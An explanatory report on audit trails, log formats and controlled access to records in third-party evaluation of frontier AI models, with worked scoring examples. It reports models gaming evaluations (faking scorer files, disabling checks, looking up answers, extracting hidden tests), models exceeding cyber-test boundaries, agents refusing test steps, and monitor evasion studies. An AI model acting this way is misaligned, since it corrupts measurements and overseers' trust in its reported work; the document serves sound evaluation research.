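# Audit trails and controlled access to findings in third-party AI model evaluation

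## Third-party evaluations and the records they leave

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation separate from the company that trained an AI model tests it. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Testers assess what harm a model could help someone do and whether its safeguards withstand attack. Developers run such tests themselves, but they also invite outsiders, partly because commercial pressure causes internal teams to miss problems and partly because governments and customers have reason to doubt a company's claims about its own product.

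Every test leaves records of the instructions the model received, what it wrote, the commands it ran and its score. A reader who doubts a published result needs those records to check it. But a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen is itself dangerous, and if test answers leak into the next model's training data (evaluators call this contamination), that model's score is unreliable. Developers, evaluators and regulators have not agreed on who should see which records.

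### Who does the testing, and for whom

Third-party AI evaluation is a small field, and its members specialise. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the main ones. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far a model can get with substantial general-purpose tasks on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers.

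Some third-party evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or automated hacking. Propensity tests check whether a model deceives or sabotages without being asked to. In safeguard tests, testers try to break the model's refusals and filters, and human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. The transcript of a failed propensity test embarrasses the developer, but the record of a successful attack on a safeguard contains working instructions for repeating it.

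Developers often commission evaluations of their own models. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025); some decline, and the compensation never depends on the result. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three functions an evaluator may serve: confirming the developer's own tests by rerunning or reviewing them, testing the safety claims with its own methods, or supplementing a team that lacks, say, a biosecurity specialist. Confirmation depends on records the developer already holds, while independent testing creates new ones on the evaluator's side. Supplementary work serves internal purposes, and outsiders may never learn that its records exist.

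### From agreement to published report

OpenAI says that evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement and then settle the scope with the developer before getting access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints (versions of the model saved before release), versions with fewer safeguards, and some of its own results. Several evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. Where an evaluation needed it, OpenAI agreed to keep no copy of the exchanges (zero data retention), so the evaluator's copy may be the only one.

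Evaluators then test the model, often with little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out what the EU AI Act expects of developers, gives 20 business days or more as the appropriate time for most model evaluations.

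The evaluator then analyses the logs, drafts a report and submits it to the developer. OpenAI reviews these drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and nothing is published without its approval. The developer may include a summary in the system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model. Some evaluators also publish their own, fuller account, as METR and Irregular did for GPT-5 and Apollo Research did for an earlier model, o1.

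The initial contract matters more for an evaluation's records than the final review does. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, a model's outputs are confidential if the model is not public on the proposed publication date, and so is anything the evaluator made by using it. This applies to individual versions and snapshots, so if OpenAI never releases the exact checkpoint an evaluator tested, the evaluator still needs written permission to publish the transcripts, even after the finished model is released.

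This sequence began to change in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Such an arrangement is called embedded assessment.

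### Log, trail, finding and report

An evaluator might give a model the same hacking exercise 200 times. For each attempt, the testing software writes an evaluation log, which records the inputs, outputs, tool use, settings and score. The part of the log that shows what the model was told, wrote and did is the transcript. If a second AI model grades the attempts, the record of its grading is a judge log. The evaluator uses these records to reach a finding, for instance that the model breaks in on 60 of 200 attempts with its safeguards off. The report presents the finding, along with the method and caveats.

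None of these is yet an audit trail, which is the set of linked records that lets someone else trace "60 out of 200" back to what was run, by whom and with what settings. Suppose the evaluator made 230 attempts and excluded 30 because the test server had crashed. The exclusions may be proper, but a reader who receives only the other 200 logs can't know about them. An audit trail would include the 30 excluded attempts, the reason for each exclusion and who decided on it.

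Charnock and colleagues use "audit trail" in its computer security sense, to mean a record of who connected to a developer's servers, which files they opened and what they did there. Such a record protects a developer against a careless or dishonest evaluator, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator's result is right.

Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A question and its answer fit on a page, but an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, can work for hours and leave thousands of commands and replies, too many to check by eye. The trail therefore has to be exportable, meaning that it can be moved out of the tool that made it, complete and in a format another party can open and check. Screenshots of a results page don't meet this requirement, and neither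 does a file full of links to a server the reader cannot reach.

An exportable audit trail need not be public, since it may go to a single regulator that restricts access to it. Conversely, an evaluator may be allowed to read everything at the developer's office but take none of it away.

### Access to the model and access to the records

How much an evaluator can learn depends first on what the developer provides. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combine them into three access levels, each including the one before.

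| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns of the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it and read its outputs and chain of thought, including versions without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Assertions about internal test runs, including any conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain it on custom data, change how it picks its words, and see the probabilities it assigns to them | Detailed descriptions of the methods behind reported results | At least 20 business days |
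| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect its internal numerical states and examine the safety filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The authors match the levels to three phrases in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. In January 2026 they judged AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies and AL3 beyond current practice, since no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

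The third column concerns records, and its lowest and highest levels differ widely. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was useful, but METR had to take it on trust. An evaluator with the full transcripts could check for itself, for example, whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

Access to a model and access to the records of its tests can be entirely separate. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained a copy for harmful uses to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI shared rollouts, the records of individual test runs, with outside assessors over several weeks and changed its procedure in response to their comments. The assessors could criticise the work without running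 it again. An evaluator with only black-box access knows little about the model's insides but has complete logs of its own tests. Hurel and colleagues also list evaluation data and results as a separate type of access from model internals.

The three levels describe what passes from developer to evaluator. They don't cover whether a regulator, a rival evaluator or a member of the public may then read the evaluator's logs, so an evaluator could reach AL3 without anyone having decided this.

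### Three demands on the records

Outsiders must be able to check the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a rerun requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric. Reruns have exposed errors in the original testing, and a slight change in wording or in a sampling setting can shift a score. Frontier models also vary from one run to the next, so even a faithful rerun will not reproduce the first result exactly, which is a reason to want the original logs as well as the documented procedure.

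Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts can contain information about specific pathogens or weak points in a safeguard, and a leak would expose it to people who could misuse it. Developers also want to protect commercial information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for keeping some safety information private, and names computing and training details as examples of the commercial kind. A single confidentiality clause can cover both kinds, but they should be treated separately because trade secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon do not justify the same degree of secrecy.

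Someone must be answerable for an evaluation's result and for how the test was run. Over 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and not be owned or governed by frontier companies. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. It attributed the incidents to test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities. Nobody can apportion responsibility for such an incident without a record of who chose the configuration.

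These demands conflict in Apollo Research's current work at OpenAI. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside the company. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have access to training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions. If they catch a model that evaded the monitors, the transcript would be the best proof, but it would also show what the monitors miss. Publishing it would expose that weakness to attackers and, through training data, to the next model, while withholding it would leave the public to rely on the six evaluators' word. If OpenAI has asked for cuts, readers also cannot tell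 whether Apollo or OpenAI decided what to leave out.

Under the terms of the pilot, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain the effect of a redaction, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will then know that something is missing, though they still won't be able to check it.

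People have proposed four ways to meet the demands together. Some want evaluators to publish the logs, so that anyone can test a finding against them. Others favour layered disclosure, in which the public, trusted bodies and the developer receive versions of a finding with different levels of detail. Supporters of embedded assessment would keep the records inside the company and send evaluators in to read them. The most technical proposal uses cryptography and secure hardware to prove facts about a record to people who never see it. These approaches can be combined, and most organisations support more than one. METR, for instance, works inside Anthropic and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

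## What a complete audit trail contains

An evaluator has to create most of an audit trail while the test is running. They can add explanations later, but they can't recover settings or transcripts that weren't saved. They therefore have to decide what to record before deciding who may read it.

Two official guides cover the contents of an audit trail. The first is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has nine countries and the European Union as members. The second is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated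 Benchmark Evaluations*, and has not published a final version. The draft carries CAISI's old name, but the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The guides agree on the main points: evaluators should state their objectives first, document their settings, track their runs and look for bugs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network drew on CAISI's draft, and NIST (2026) described the network's early consensus as a reflection of CAISI's own efforts. The draft goes further on reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it advises evaluators to consider reporting the result for each test item as well as the average, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.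 The network asks evaluators to retain full logs but does not cover how to interpret results.

Both guides cover automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. The network excludes safeguard tests, propensity tests and human uplift studies. It refers people who evaluate agents to other guides, though it thinks many of its practices also apply to agent evaluations. It therefore gives the least advice on the tests whose records are most sensitive.

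### An example with 300 attempts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and three attempts at each, with the model's safeguards switched on. A scoring program marks 120 of the 300 attempts as successes, a rate of 40%. A reviewer then reads the transcripts and finds that in 30 of those 120 attempts the model never broke in. The scoring program checked only for a file with a certain name, and the model had created an empty file with that name.

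The success rate is 30% (90 of 300 attempts) if the evaluator counts the 30 attempts as failures, or 33.3% (90 of 270) if the evaluator discards them because the test was faulty. The reviewer also finds six other attempts that expose a weakness in the model's safeguards. Their scores stand, so the percentages don't change, but their transcripts show how to get around the safeguards.

An honest report could include any of the three percentages. An outside reader has to work out from the record how the evaluator arrived at the one reported, and whether another would have been fairer.

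### Purpose and protocol

The record should begin with the evaluation's purpose and what it measures, both of which the network asks evaluators to settle before they run anything. In the example, the rate at which the model breaks into its target differs from the rate at which it satisfies the scoring program. If the evaluator set out to measure break-ins, the 30 attempts are failures and 30% is the natural result. An evaluator who hasn't recorded the purpose can choose it after seeing which number looks better.

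The protocol is the full procedure, from choosing tasks to scoring. The network considers preregistration good practice, in which colleagues review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before anyone connects to the model. A useful protocol would also include rules for handling attempts that exploit a loophole or crash.

The protocol also has to specify the statistic. The 40% is an average over attempts, but evaluators often report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The 120 successes could come from 40 tasks that the model solved on all three attempts, or they could be spread so that every task has at least one, so the pass@3 score could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. An evaluator who picks the statistic afterwards could therefore report very different scores from the same results. A dated protocol prevents this if readers can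 trust the date, which a cryptographic hash lodged with an outsider would help to prove.

### The model under test

The record needs the model's name and exact version, the provider that served it, and serving settings such as how much text the model could take in at once and whether the provider had stored its weights at reduced precision to save computing power. The network warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A fault in the serving software can also weaken a model in ways that are hard to spot in an average score. The network suggests comparing early results with published ones and investigating large gaps. The record should include that comparison, because a low score from a badly served model gives false reassurance about what the model can do.

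An evaluator who can't name the snapshot behind a transcript also can't tell whether OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover it.

The network also asks evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and to justify the setting by the purpose of the test. A refusal normally counts as a failed attempt, so a score with safeguards on reflects what an ordinary user could get out of the model. Running the same tasks with safeguards off comes closer to measuring the model's underlying ability. Evaluators who tried to bypass the safeguards should also document their methods and the effects.

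### Prompts, tools, settings and code

The record should include the exact prompts. Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University reports that the agents often coped with technical failures, such as a service timing out, but stumbled when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. A paraphrased prompt is therefore a poor basis for a rerun.

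A complete audit trail also needs a list of the model's tools. Models under test have searched for benchmark answers online, switched off failing checks and found solution files left in the test environment. A reader who knows that the model had internet access can consider whether it looked up the answers it got right.

Sampling settings govern how the model picks its words. The best known, temperature, controls how random the choice is. The network notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests. Increasing reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, generally raises both performance and cost. Limits on time and text can also affect results, and an attempt cut off halfway through a break-in is different evidence from one that ran its course and failed.

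The code behind all of this changes, so the network asks for the commit hash, an identifier that the version-control system Git gives to each saved state of a program. In the example, the flaw is in the scoring program, so outsiders can look for it only if they have the right version. The network also recommends version numbers that distinguish a bug fix from a redesign. If the evaluator repairs the file check and reruns the test, the flawed scores are labeled 1.0.0 and the sound ones 1.0.1.

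### Logs, run tags and changes

The empty files are visible only in the logs, not in the 40% average. The network considers summary statistics insufficient on their own and asks evaluators to keep everything the model received and produced, along with the test environment's responses. To detect cheating, NIST recommends reviewing transcripts, with help from AI tools when there are too many for people to read.

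If a second model scored the answers, the evaluator should also keep the judge model's logs. They show whether a wrong score came from the tested model's answer or from how the judge scored it. The network wants evaluators to check a judge's output against human judgements on a representative sample, and readers can use the results to decide how far to trust the other scores.

Each log also needs a tag stating the purpose of its run, because an evaluator makes many runs that should not count as results. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests setting aside two to five test items for exploration, then using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final measurement, with no overlap. Without tags, an outside reader can't tell a tuning run from a final one. Tags also protect the evaluator, because a few hundred failures from a misconfigured server would otherwise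 look like suppressed results.

The network asks evaluators to record every change to the protocol, the reason for it, and its effect on the results, along with any settings they tried and dropped. Suppose the evaluator in the example tested ten prompts and kept the best. The record would let a reader judge how thorough the search behind the 40% result was. If the evaluator tried only one prompt, the model may be capable of much more than 40%.

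### Review, exclusions and reruns

The record should name the reviewers and list which attempts they read and what they decided. If the reviewer in the example read only the 120 successes, the review could only lower the success rate, yet scoring errors occur in both directions. Princeton University describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, where an incorrect answer key can penalise an agent that solved the task. Some of the 180 recorded failures might likewise be real break-ins. The 30% figure is correct only if none are, so the record should show an outside reader whether anyone checked.

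The record has to identify each excluded attempt as well as give the reason for excluding it, because the result can depend on which attempts the evaluator dropped. The 33.3% comes from pooling the 270 remaining attempts. Another common method averages the attempts at each task first and then averages the tasks. Suppose the 30 exploits occurred on 30 different tasks. The task-by-task method then gives 30% if the model failed the other two attempts at every one of those tasks, or 40%, the same as before the review, if it genuinely succeeded at both attempts every time.

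The evaluator could also repair the scoring program and run the 30 attempts again, which would produce another result. This is legitimate as long as the original attempts stay in the record. An evaluator who reruns failures and keeps only the latest try will overstate the model's success rate.

### Who opened or altered the record

An audit trail should also log every change to a record, with the name of the person who made it, the time, the reason and the old value. It should include an access history that lists who opened or copied which files. Without one, nobody can trace a leak of the six sensitive transcripts or work out who could have passed the test questions into a training set.

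Guidance on retaining records and tracking access to them is sparse. The network tells evaluators to retain their logs but doesn't specify for how long, and it doesn't ask for an access history. The three parts of CAISI's draft cover objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysis and reporting. None is devoted to the custody of records after the report is released.

The network also acknowledges that small evaluators may have to set priorities, but it doesn't specify which items should come first. They would do well to start with information available only during the run, such as full logs and version details, since a reviewer can still record the reason for an exclusion a week later.

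### What an Inspect log file holds

Testing software can record much of the list without extra work. Inspect, UK AISI's framework for running evaluations, does this by default. UK AISI explains the log format in *Log Files* and lists its fields in *inspect_ai.log*.

Inspect would put the whole example into one file. In Inspect's terms, the set of 100 hacking tasks is one "task", each item in it is a "sample", and each round of attempts is an "epoch". The file's header lists the date, model, settings, software package versions, overall scores and Git commit. A flag in the header called "dirty" marks cases where the code on the evaluator's machine contained changes missing from that commit, which means the published code may not be the code that ran.

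The audit trail also contains 300 sample records, one for each attempt. Each includes the input, the conversation, the score, the events along the way, any errors or retries, and any limit that stopped the attempt. If a different model was substituted during an attempt, the record lists that too. For many providers, Inspect also saves the identifier of each request, so an evaluator can point the developer to a particular exchange. If the developer agreed to keep no data, however, it may have no record of that exchange to compare.

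The audit trail also records human decisions. When a reviewer corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the file keeps the original value alongside the new one, records who made the change and when, and Inspect recalculates the overall result. The file records changes to settings during a run in a similar way. If an evaluator doubled the time limit after 150 attempts, an outside reader could see who changed it and when, and compare the success rates before and after.

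The format has gaps that a recipient should know about:

- By default, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. Evaluators have to switch on full logging.
- The reason for an edit is optional, and the author's name is whatever text the editor types.
- Anyone with permission to write to the file can change it without using the editing function. The history is reliable only if everyone went through the proper route, and later sections of an audit trail, such as hashes and signatures, exist to catch those who didn't.
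- Nothing in the file lists its readers. An access history has to come from the system that stores it.

The preregistered protocol, the effect of each protocol change and the reviewer's coverage also have no dedicated place. These are matters of human judgement that the evaluator has to write up and attach.

### What a summary table loses

Log files can run to several gigabytes, so people are tempted to send a table instead. Inspect can produce tables with one row per log, sample, message or event, according to UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*.

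A table with one row per log reduces the 300 attempts to a single line with the model's name and a score of 40%, or 30% if someone exported it after the correction. The recipient can't tell that the score was corrected. A table with 300 rows, one per attempt, is far more useful because it shows how the successes are distributed across tasks. The model might solve the same 40 tasks every time, or succeed unpredictably on about two attempts in five. A defender would respond differently to these two patterns, because the first shows which systems need attention.

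The pattern also changes the standard error. If every attempt is an independent draw with a 40% chance of success, the standard error of the rate is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 300, or about 2.8 percentage points. If the model always solves the same 40 tasks, repeat attempts add no information about how it would do on similar tasks, so the effective sample size is 100 and the standard error rises to 4.9 points. Readers can't tell from a one-row table which figure applies.

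Even a table with 300 rows leaves out a lot. Inspect's quick summaries keep the value of each score but omit the rest of the score record, the conversation and the events. After the correction, such a table contains 90 successes and 210 failures, with nothing to distinguish the 30 changed scores from the other failures. The recipient can recalculate the success rate but can't check whether the reviewer was right to change those scores.

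Full exports also carry a security risk. UK AISI points out that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, including the name of the program that scores it. Opening the log does not execute the code it names, but rerunning the test or rescoring the attempts does, so UK AISI advises doing either only with trusted logs. A sceptical outsider lacks that trust, so an evaluator can help by sending the scoring code separately for the outsider to inspect before running anything.

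### Recovering each number

With the full record, a stranger can rebuild every result in the example.

| Result | What the stranger does | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 300 (40%) | Counts the original scores in the final run | Run tag, task and attempt numbers, oldest value in each score's history |
| 90 of 300 (30%) | Counts the current scores and checks the 30 altered ones against the transcripts | Edit history with author and reason, transcripts, scoring code at the recorded commit |
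| 90 of 270 (33.3%) | Removes the 30 attempts and counts again | Identity of each excluded attempt, reason for exclusion, protocol's rule on exclusions |
| Six attempts that expose a safeguard weakness | Finds the flagged attempts and reads them | Reviewer's flag, safeguard settings, transcripts |

In Inspect, an evaluator can mark the 30 attempts as unscored, which keeps them in the file but leaves them out of the averages. The header then counts 270 scored attempts and 30 unscored ones. Inspect combines the attempts at each task before it averages across tasks, so its headline figure may differ from the pooled rate of 33.3%, which the stranger should calculate from the individual attempts. If the log belongs to an Inspect evaluation set, marking the 30 as invalid instead makes the software retry the log the next time someone runs the set.

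Inspect has no ready-made field for a safeguard weakness, but a reviewer can add a second score to the six attempts alongside the break-in score, for example one named "safeguard weakness" with the value 1. The reviewer can then share the flag in a table without sharing the transcripts. A reader who can't open the six transcripts has to accept six scores on trust, but even if all six were wrong, the rate over 300 attempts would change by only two percentage points. That reader has much less reason to accept the claim about the safeguards, because all the evidence for it is in those six transcripts.

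### Shared schemas and reporting templates

A schema is a formal list of the fields a file may contain and the type of data in each. Inspect can print a schema for its logs, which lets another organisation write its own software to read them or search for missing entries. Docent, an analysis tool from Transluce, already imports Inspect logs. It turns each attempt into a separate record and carries over the messages, the scores, and details such as the task and attempt number.

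Conversion errors can go unnoticed. UK AISI's release notes for Inspect list a fix for a bug that dropped the combined scores for repeated attempts when users converted certain logs. A recipient should ask for the original file alongside any converted copy. An edit can also satisfy the schema even if it is false or its reason field is empty.

Reporting templates are for readers who will not read the logs. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, surveyed recent work on evaluation and found that published results often omit the metric, the prompting method or even the ability that a test is meant to measure. They propose a short card that the developer fills in when it releases a model. For each test, the card names the ability, the benchmark and the metric, and gives the score with and without special prompting. It also has a separate block for safety tests and a space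 for footnotes. Every card has the same boxes, so readers can easily see when one is blank. The sample card for OLMo 2, an open language model, lists a score of 85.1 on a set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

CAISI's draft offers reporting practices instead of a card to fill in. Besides results for each item and the release of transcripts, it calls for suitably qualified claims. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out broader principles for developers, government agencies and independent evaluators alike, and presents them as consistent with both the draft and the network's guide. (ISED is the Canadian government's innovation department.)

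On an EvalCard, the 300 attempts would be one line, with a score of 30% and perhaps a footnote about the scoring flaw. The card has no field for exclusions or later corrections, and its designers wanted it to be quick to write. A reader could still find the evidence if each score came with the identifier of its log file and the commit hash of the code that produced it.

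## The case for publishing evaluation logs

An identifier for a log file is useful only to a reader who can open the file. Supporters of publication by default want evaluators to release logs with every score unless they have a good reason to withhold them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a model release at present "asks the public to trust benchmark results without evidence". They work at Princeton, UK AISI, Apollo Research, Transluce and elsewhere, so some of them belong to organisations that would have to release their own logs. They want released logs to become the "default expectation" for developers' internal evaluations and for major benchmarks and leaderboards, though "with appropriately gated access".

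Advocates of publishing evaluation logs argue first that a score contains little information, usually just a pass or fail for each task. Anyone who relies on the score has to assume that it reflects real ability, that the ability will carry over to ordinary use, and that the agent did nothing dangerous during the test. None of these assumptions can be checked from the score alone. For example, two agents can give the same honest answer even though one of them first considered, in its working text, whether to deceive the testers.

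Supporters also want outsiders to check the logs, because evaluators tend to look for the faults they expect and outsiders look for different ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends sharing transcripts so that third parties can spot problems such as cheating and confirm that different evaluators ran a test under the same conditions.

### Mistakes that strangers found

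SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug from an open-source project and asks for a fix. The bugs are old, so later versions of the code already contain the fixes. Users of the benchmark discovered that agents could read those later versions in the project history left inside the test environment. The SWE-bench repository hosts logs for the entries on its leaderboard, so outsiders could assess how far the loophole had affected the published results without rerunning the entries.

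CAISI itself benefited from other evaluators' logs. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and the benchmark's documentation didn't make clear which setting was preferred. CAISI learned only from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they ran the benchmark without internet access.

Both episodes are modest, but they are direct evidence for publishing the logs. Much of the other evidence shows only that somebody should read them, which a diligent evaluator could do in private.

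### Scores that were too low

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a case in which a score alone would have been misleading. Their guide draws on staff from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups. Its running example is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. The team ran each puzzle ten times and got unexpectedly low scores. They found in the transcripts that some agents had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

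The score had combined these refusals with genuine attempts that failed. Safety evaluators need to tell the two apart because rewording a request may get past a refusal but won't give a model a skill it lacks. The problem extends beyond one puzzle set. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on a review of 6,390 transcripts that also found refusals, along with faults in how agents used their tools.

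In another case, the test was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a 50-task part of the customer service benchmark whose answer-key errors Princeton had already noted. They tested 13 models using the benchmark's usual measure, the share of tasks that an agent solves on every one of several attempts, here five. They looked first at tasks that almost no agent solved and at those where the stronger agents did worse. They then had two AI judges compare the logs with the official answers and checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

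The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the discarded tasks. Broken tasks would produce a low score, but the method also made one more likely. The team started from tasks that agents had failed and used a rubric under which the AI judges were to skip any run marked as a pass, so it was unlikely to find tasks that were too easy. An earlier audit of the same benchmark by a team at Amazon provides better evidence that the tasks were broken. That team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, however, so careful readers of the same material can still reach different verdicts.

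### Scores that were too high

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. A model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or meaning to deceive anyone. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. An AI tool searched the transcripts, and people confirmed every successful case.

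On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up a published solution online and one in which o3 did, together 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks by tricks such as disabling a check that the code was failing. The highest rate was on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to cause a specified effect, such as making a server unresponsive. Several models caused the effect some other way. GPT-4o sent one server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. Such successes made up 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs.

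All these rates are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. The 0.3% would barely change an average score, but the 4.8% could matter a good deal. If a model succeeded on 20% of its attempts, and cheating accounted for 4.8 of those 20 points, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports 16 cheats among 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. That percentage is a share of successes, while CAISI's is a share of all logs, so they can't be compared directly. Someone with both sets of logs could recalculate them on the same basis.

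Failed attempts at cheating do not show up in a score. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and that none of the guesses succeeded.

Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory the reply that evaluators should simply build better tests, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut as tasks grow longer and agents more capable. CAISI's experience supports this doubt. After seeing in the logs what agents were doing, CAISI rewrote its rules for them and restricted their internet access.

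### Equal scores, different conduct

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) released the largest set of logs among these studies, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000, and published every log. They point out that a benchmark for web agents gives zero to an agent that declines to answer and also to one that leaks a user's credit card details while failing. In the logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the official answer, either in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

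Kirgis and colleagues found a similar contrast on τ-Bench. They counted how often each agent gave in on 13 sound tasks in which a simulated customer presses for something that airline policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, so an airline comparing only scores would not have learned that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

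Kapoor and colleagues also caught an error that would have invalidated some of their own results. One of the agents they tested came from the official τ-Bench repository, and its worked examples included real questions from the test. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the agent from their analysis. Because they found the leak in their own logs, the case is an argument for reading logs rather than for publishing them. But anyone else could have used the same agent, and readers who saw only a score could not have detected the leak.

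### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on how the evaluator treats a few attempts. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not a measure of how long the model can keep running. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Each model METR tests makes several attempts at every task, about eight in the runs that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. METR then relates success to human completion time and finds the task length at which the success rate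 falls to one half.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
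|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The long tasks explain much of the gap, because they show how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. Suppose the model cheats on all eight attempts at a task that takes a person 15 hours. If those attempts count as failures, the model looks unable to do 15-hour tasks. If they count as successes, it looks able to do them every time, and the estimate exceeds the length of the longest task in the set. If METR discards them, it has no evidence about that task. METR did lose all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is why the upper limit of the middle estimate is more than five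 years of full-time work.

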